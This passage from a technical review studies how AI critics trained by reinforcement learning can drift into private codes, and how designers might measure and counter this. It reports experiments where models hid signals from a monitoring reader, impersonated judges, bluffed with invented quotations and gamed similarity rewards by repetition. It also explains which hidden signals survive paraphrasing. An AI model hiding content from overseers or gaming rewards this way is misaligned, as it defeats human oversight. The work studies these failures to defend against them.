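In theory this is never negative, because V always includes decoders that ignore the message. It can be zero even for a message that contains every detail of a bug, if the reader has no way to decrypt it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

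gap = I_receiver − I_Sentinel

normalized gap = gap / I_receiver

Reader gain is the practical estimate of I_V, but real readers may perform worse than the best decoder and can even do worse with a message than without it.

For example, suppose the receiver and the Sentinel each repair 40% of programs without critiques. With the critiques, the receiver repairs 70% and the Sentinel 52%. The gap is 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points, and the normalized gap is 18/30 = 0.6, so the Sentinel misses 60% of the receiver's improvement. The table adds three hypothetical changes to this case.

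| Situation | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original critiques | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Sentinel thinks for longer | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Paraphrase makes the hidden content plain | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase removes the hidden content | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models trained to use private code words while tracking a coin. A model that shared none of the receiver's code words could use only about 8% of the information in the reasoning, while one that shared half of them could use about 71%. When the two readers were identical, the gap between them was close to zero, as it should be.

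The researchers also trained a model to write loan summaries whose tone depended on the applicant's nationality. The trained model and an untrained one both predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time from these summaries, so there was no positive gap between them. The researchers don't count this as steganography because any capable model can read tone. But neither model could work out the applicant's nationality from the summary. An overseer could likewise understand a critique's slant without knowing what caused it, and the gap wouldn't reveal the problem.

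A positive gap has several possible causes. The Sentinel may be less capable than the receiver, and the measure can't distinguish deliberate hiding from accidental differences in understanding. The measure doesn't test whether the message looks ordinary, so openly garbled feedback that worked on the receiver would also produce a large gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels of different ability, and using people as the Sentinel when the aim is human oversight.

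The result also depends on the task. In one test, the gap for the same partly enciphered text was almost zero when readers used it to answer a question, but large when they had to tell whether it contained a remark about being in an evaluation. Measuring only how well readers repair programs could therefore miss hidden content that served another purpose.

### More time to read, and paraphrasing

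When Anwar and colleagues made the Sentinel reason for longer about the text with code words, it more often worked out what the words meant, which narrowed the gap. A human reader's low gain may also come from having too little time. For example, the 45 seconds per solution that Kirchner and colleagues allowed would leave little time to work out an unfamiliar convention.

In another experiment, a Sentinel judged loan summaries correctly only 47.8% of the time, compared with the 70% possible without the hidden signal. Its accuracy rose to 65.2% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, so much of the original shortfall had come from unfamiliar writing rather than hidden information.

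Paraphrasing is harder to interpret because it can leave a hidden signal in place and can also change the critique's claims, though in principle it could remove the signal and keep the claims. Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on six signals they had planted in loan summaries, two each in the layout, wording and meaning. A mild paraphrase fully removed only one. An aggressive paraphrase disrupted all four signals in the layout and wording but left the two in the meaning almost intact. It also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same figure, a twelvefold error.

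If a receiver does worse with paraphrased critiques, the paraphrase may have removed either a hidden signal or useful advice. If the receiver does equally well, the critiques may have had no hidden signal, or the signal may have survived paraphrasing. These signals were planted deliberately, so signals that arise during reinforcement learning might be easier to disrupt.

Anwar and colleagues got better results by rewarding a small paraphrasing model for narrowing the gap and penalizing it when its paraphrase changed the receiver's answer. The trained model nearly eliminated the gap on the coin task by making the code words' meaning available to the Sentinel, without reducing what the receiver could use. A paraphraser trained without the reward for narrowing the gap did not achieve this. The method requires a Sentinel and a task with known answers.

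### Searches for hidden answers

Nobody appears to have measured a steganographic gap for critics trained on revisions. GPT-4o rated Xi and colleagues' successful critiques highly, which suggests that most contained sound advice, but they may also have conveyed something else.

The closest direct search for hidden content examined hints that one model writes before another answers. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write short hints for questions about images. They based the reward on how the hints changed the answers of three frozen models. They then tried to recover answers from the hints and audited the hints manually, and found no hidden answers.

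This result is encouraging, but the hint writer had little opportunity or incentive to hide content. It never saw the answer key, so it could reveal only an answer it had worked out itself. Its reward was averaged over models from three companies, so it had little to gain from exploiting the peculiarities of any one model. A harder test would give a critic the answer key, penalize it for revealing the answer, and compare how much its feedback helps the receiving model with how much it helps capable people who have plenty of time to read it.

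## Training choices that keep feedback usable by people

Designers can limit drift by changing the critic's language, the receiver or the reward. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies by measuring whether people can still use a trained critic's feedback, so the evidence for them comes from other systems and indirect measures.

### Staying near human language

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy, because it means changing only one number. How large the number has to be depends on how often the reference model already writes the drifted critique. Suppose that this critique raises the receiver's chance of success by 20 percentage points over a plain one, and that the reference model writes M plain critiques for every drifted one. By the formula derived earlier, the two are equally common at the optimum when

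β = 0.2 / ln M

| Drifted critique | M | β for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A garbled signal | 1,000,000 | 0.0145 |
| "The variable names are unclear," about a faulty loop | 50 | 0.051 |
| "The loop starts at n − k + 1." | 2 | 0.29 |

CTRL's β of 0.001 is far below all three. But a larger penalty also holds back changes people would welcome. Suppose the reference model writes an unusually good diagnosis once for every thousand ordinary critiques, and the diagnosis adds the same 20 points. With β at 0.29, training would only double the odds of that diagnosis. A penalty strong enough to stop cryptic remarks would therefore also stop the critic from learning much.

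Choosing among a frozen model's critiques, as the reranking speaker did with captions, also works well against garbled text, but the model has to write perhaps 20 critiques for every one the receiver reads. Selection alone can still produce shared assumptions, as it did with "Mike has a hat".

Another approach lets the model drift a little and then pulls it back. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, did this with the French-to-English-to-German game in four repeated steps:

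1. A copy of the sender, called the teacher, trains briefly with the receiver to get the German right.
2. The teacher translates many French captions into English.
3. The original sender, called the student, learns to imitate these translations for a limited number of steps.
4. The receiver adapts to the student, and the student becomes the starting point for the next teacher.

The method draws on theories of how human languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the last. A student trained only briefly to imitate its teacher should pick up the teacher's regular patterns and miss many of its oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

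Before joint training, the two models together had a German BLEU score of 15.7, and the sender had an English score of 29.4.

| Training | Change in German BLEU | Change in English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver only, sender frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both, rewarded only on the German | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

Lu and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary translation examples into the joint training. When these examples made up a small share of the training signal, German improved by a similar amount but the English drifted. Larger shares stopped the drift, but German scores were 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

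The repeated imitation improved the fluency of the English more than its meaning. A model that matched captions with photographs did no better with the English than before. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English soon got much worse while the German kept improving. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that models trained this way assign lower probability to human-written text, while mixing in examples can lead to a collapse late in training. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

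A reset can also act directly on the model's weights, without the imitation step. Training keeps a running average of the weights and periodically resets the model to that average, then resets the average to the starting model. The average retains some of what the model has learned, so the model doesn't have to start over after each reset.

Resets can fail to remove a critic's private conventions, because these can be perfectly regular. "Mention the starting position only when it is too high" is an easy rule to imitate, so the student would probably learn it from the teacher along with everything else.

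### Changing the receiver

A critic gains less from a private code when it has to help several receivers. Suppose a garbled cue raises one receiver's success rate by 20 points but has no effect on three others. If the critic's reward is the average of the four, the cue adds only 5 points. With a β of 0.01 and reference odds of one in a million, the optimal critic's odds of using the cue fall from about 485 to 1 in favor to about 6,700 to 1 against. A reward based on the lowest of the four scores would remove the benefit, but the weakest receiver would then largely determine what the critic learned.

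None of this helps if the cue works on all four receivers, because the average then rises by the full 20 points. This can happen, since evil twins transferred between models. Using receivers from different companies, like the three that Hou and colleagues used for their hint writer, makes a shared quirk less likely, but the receivers may still share an assumption that no person would make.

Using four receivers also requires four times as many revisions as using one. Sending each critique to one receiver, chosen at random, would avoid the extra revisions but make the scores noisier. In a GRPO group, a poor critique that went to a strong receiver could score higher than a good one that went to a weak receiver. Using one receiver for a whole group of critiques and another for the next group would be better.

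A held-out receiver is used only as a check and doesn't affect the critic's reward. If the feedback starts helping it less while helping the training receiver more, the critic may be using a private code, or its advice may suit the training receiver's particular abilities. The check becomes less reliable if designers repeatedly use it to pick the best checkpoint, because they are then selecting critics for their effect on the held-out receiver too.

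Changing receivers matters most under co-training, where critic and receiver can develop a convention together. Lu and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a population of agents so that no pair would stray from the common language. Training could likewise rotate a critic among older versions of its receiver and fresh copies that have never read its feedback. The fresh copies wouldn't know the convention, so the critic would have to keep writing in a way they could follow. A person reading a single critique is in much the same position, but a fresh copy is still a model and may follow feedback that a person can't.

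A separate model can also paraphrase each critique before the receiver sees it. The critic is then not rewarded for wording, spacing or punctuation that the paraphrase changes. A signal like "vex 7 7 oblong" would probably stop working, because it has no meaning to restate. "The loop starts at n − k + 1" would still work after any accurate paraphrase, because the receiver responds to what the sentence mentions. Signals in the meaning also largely survived in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. A paraphraser for code critiques would need to leave line numbers and variable names unchanged, so the critic could still use them to carry a signal.

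The overseer should read the same text as the receiver. If a paraphraser is good at inferring what terse or broken feedback means, the critic's text can deteriorate while the paraphrases remain clear. That may be acceptable if the overseer and the receiver both read the paraphrase, but not if they read different texts.

### Checking verdicts and claims

The remedies so far leave the critic's reward dependent on revisions. Designers can also reward the critic for something in the critique itself, such as a correct verdict. In Critique-RL, a simple rule extracts the critic's verdict on the answer and compares it with the known truth. This is easy to do wherever the truth is known, and it counters the skewed verdicts described earlier. The critic also judges each step of a solution, but the reward that Xi and colleagues define depends only on the final verdict, so a false or unreadable explanation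 could accompany a correct verdict.

Comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote covers much more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers to the same request, criticize them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with about 26% of its correct choices. Wang and colleagues therefore used this reward:

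| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid layout | −1 |
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, critique unlike the human one | 1 |
| Right choice, critique similar to the human one | 1 + λ |

Here λ is at most 1. A language model lists the main points of both critiques and measures their overlap with

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the model made. A critique counts as similar if F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is above 0.5. This comparison gave the right result for 86% of 49 hand-labeled critiques. When the researchers instead asked the same language model whether each critique was correct, it was right only 49% of the time.

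The critics learned to exploit this reward too. Wang and colleagues first tried recall alone, and the critic learned to make too many points. Suppose a person makes two points and the critic makes ten, including both of the person's. Recall is 1, but precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Switching to F1 therefore removed the incentive. After longer training, the critic began to repeat the same point, and the similarity reward kept rising while the critic's choices got worse. The researchers then instructed the comparison model to look for repetition first.

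With these repairs, the extra reward made the critiques more specific. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after training on correct choices alone, and relied less on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critiques to rewrite answers, its success rate was 87.2% on programming problems and 68.4% on mathematics problems, compared with 82.3% and 67.0% with the other critic's feedback. In this case, bringing critiques closer to human ones didn't make them less useful to the model that revised the answers.

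Rewarding the critic for similarity to human critiques should work well against semantic drift. If the human critique says that the loop starts too late, "The variable names are unclear" doesn't match it. The main disadvantage is that the critic also loses reward for finding a real error that the person missed, and finding such errors is one of the main reasons to have AI critics. Human critiques are also expensive. Wang and colleagues had them for about 36,000 of their 164,000 examples and trained another model to predict the similarity reward for the rest. They had to keep updating that model because its predictions became less accurate as the critic changed. The whole arrangement made each training step 26% longer for the smaller critic and 17% longer for the larger one.

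### Persuading a judge

In debate training, the critic writes for a judge instead of for a model that revises the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a weaker, frozen model, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remainder.

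When Kenton and colleagues trained the generator without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

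Debate removes one reason for a private code to develop, because a generator and a critic with opposed rewards can't both gain from a secret signal the way a cooperating critic and receiver can. The critic also has to write something that a less capable reader will accept.

But the critic can still exploit the judge. Without a limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they left the critic less room to explain subtle errors clearly. The researchers expect that players in debate training will usually exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

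The critic also became less honest when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that couldn't reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, although the generator used similar tactics. These arguments are easy to read, so debate can prevent obscure feedback and still mislead people.

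### Writing for a weaker reader

The prover-verifier game also has a weaker model read the text, but it rewards correctness along with persuasion. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed the game in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to counter the loss of clarity they had seen after rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The game has two players. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, estimates whether each one is correct. Each round has two stages:

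1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do so.

The verifier's next set of examples then includes the sneaky solutions, so a trick that works in one round is less likely to work in the next. The judge in the debate experiment was frozen, so it could not improve in this way.

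People with 45 seconds per solution got better and faster at checking the helpful solutions over the rounds. By the end, they were as good at checking these as they were at checking solutions from before reinforcement learning, even though the model now solved substantially more problems. It solved fewer than a model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness, a gap they call the legibility tax. The correctness-only model's solutions were much harder to check. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on such highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

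The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but unclear. The researchers can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but it makes sense that a very weak verifier can't check the solutions, while one as strong as the prover can check them without a clear explanation.

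*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by having one model learn to solve the problems and a separate translator turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. Clarity improved in the examples with no loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

A critic could divide the work similarly, working out its diagnosis in private and then writing it up for a weaker reader. The receiving model would have to use the same write-up as the overseer. Otherwise, the critic's original text could keep drifting, and people would have to rely on the write-up being a faithful translation of it.

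### Certifying a vocabulary

All these methods reward whole critiques, but *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) tests individual terms. Two agents judge whether a term such as "harmful" applies to each of the same series of cases. The test counts how often one agent says yes and the other says no, and a term passes only if the true rate of contradiction is very likely below a chosen limit. For important decisions, the agents may then use only terms that have passed.

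The estimate allows for luck in small samples. If the agents never contradict each other in k comparisons, the upper limit on their true rate of contradiction, with 95% confidence, is

2.71 / (k + 2.71)

With a permitted rate of 5%, a term therefore needs at least 52 comparisons without a contradiction, and more if there are any.

| Test | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Reduction | Terms certified, of 6 |
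|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, some meanings differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 72% | 2.6 on average |
| Simulation, meanings are random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 96% | 0.2 on average |
| Two small language models | 5.3% | 2.6% | 51% | 2 |

The reductions are less impressive than they look because the agents achieve them by giving up most of their words. In 95 of the 100 simulations with random meanings, no term passed. The two language models that Schoenegger and colleagues trained to moderate content by different standards could keep only "benign" and "sensitive". They lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly do without.

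When one of the two parties is a critic, the other should be a person, because two models that both used "punk" for "child" would pass the test with each other. A critic and several programmers could examine the same programs and decide whether "off by one" or "not atomic" applied to each. This would catch semantic drift in the words they tested. The tests would have to continue during training. In one simulation, when an agent changed what it meant by a certified term, disagreement over certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% until a new test removed the affected term.

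Certification can't detect drift in how a critic combines words. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". Every word of "The loop starts at n − k + 1" would pass certification, and so would the whole sentence, because it is true. Certification also assumes that agents use terms the same way in the test as they do elsewhere.

### A combined objective

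Most of these remedies leave a gap that another could cover. The ratings in the table are partly inferred, because most of the remedies have not been tested against every kind of drift.

| Training choice | Works best against | What can get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Garbled text | Ordinary sentences with a new use | Slower learning |
| Choosing among a frozen model's critiques | Garbled text | Shared assumptions | Many critiques per answer |
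| Resets | Garbled text | Regular private conventions | Repeated retraining |
| Several receivers | Codes that work on one model | Conventions all the models share | More revisions |
| Paraphrase | Signals in the exact wording | Signals in the meaning | Lost or altered details |
| Reward for true verdicts | Leaning verdicts | Anything in the explanation | Needs known answers |
| Similarity to human critiques | False or irrelevant claims | Signals in the phrasing | Penalizes errors only the critic finds |
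| Debate | Codes between critic and generator | Bluffing | Length limits, harder training |
| A weaker reader | Text that only strong models can use | Conventions the reader shares | Some accuracy |
| Certified vocabulary | New meanings for single words | New meanings for combinations | A much smaller vocabulary |

The second stage of Critique-RL already combines three terms: a reward for a correct revision, a reward for a true verdict, and a KL penalty that keeps the critic close to the version that came out of the first stage. A second reader can be added as a fourth term:

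J = E[ r_refine + β₁ · r_verdict + w · r_reader ] − β₂ · KL

The new term, r_reader, is 1 if a weaker model that hasn't trained with the critic repairs the answer after reading the critique, and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets how much the term counts.

In the example of the faulty average, suppose that the critic can write either of two critiques. Both correctly call the program wrong, so the verdict term is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. These success rates are invented:

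| Critique | Receiver repairs | Second reader repairs | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The loop starts at n − k + 1." | 70% | 38% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| "The loop starts one position too late and misses a reading. Start at n − k." | 64% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The cryptic critique earns more reward than the explanation when there is no second reader. The explanation earns more once the second reader's weight exceeds about 0.27, as it does at a weight of 0.5. Under the KL penalty, a small difference in reward can become a large difference in how often the critic writes each one. If the reference model writes the explanation twice as often as the cryptic critique and β₂ is 0.01, the optimum favors the cryptic critique by about 200 to 1 without the second reader and the explanation by about 300 to 1 with it. Switching to the explanation lowers the receiver's success by 6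 points.

The second reader must be unable to repair the program without the critique, because otherwise its success would reveal little about the feedback. Sullivan and Koller dealt with a similar issue by hiding the mathematics problem from the models that read the reasoning, so that these models couldn't solve it themselves. A strong model is also a poor judge of whether a weaker reader could follow the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can look coherent while skipping a step that only a strong model can fill in.

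Having a second reader does not discourage the critic from giving away the answer, because doing so helps both readers succeed. A designer who wants critiques that teach would still need a separate rule against giving away answers.

### When the stand-in can be gamed

The second reader is also a model, so the critic can learn to exploit it too. Suppose that the second reader in the example, like the receiver, tends to change any number that a critique mentions. It might then repair 58% of programs after the cryptic remark instead of 38%. The remark would score 0.99 against the explanation's 0.94, and training would favor it again, although people would understand it no better.

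The experiments support the objection. Kenton and colleagues' critic fooled a weak judge by bluffing, and Wang and colleagues' critic repeated itself to raise its similarity score. Kirchner and colleagues tested a version of their game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy in checking the solutions didn't change significantly. That trial had design flaws, however.

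Rewarding a critic for what the second reader achieves, rather than for what it believes, removes the reward for deception but may slow learning. A debate critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a correct solution. Under the combined objective, a critic whose bluff leads the second reader to make the wrong repair gets no reward from the second reader's term. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent and hard to persuade.

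Designers can also make the second reader harder for the critic to adapt to, by retraining it on critiques that fooled it or by replacing it with a model from another company. Neither step addresses conventions that models share but people don't. Only human readers can reveal those, and they can't read every critique. At 45 seconds each, the 1.2 million critiques that CTRL's critic writes during training would take people 15,000 hours to read. But a trial like the one described earlier needs only about 75 hours for each version of the critic, so designers could run one with people at a few checkpoints. If the second reader's gain keeps rising while people's gain falls, the second reader is no longer a good substitute for people, and the designers should return to an earlier checkpoint and replace the second reader.
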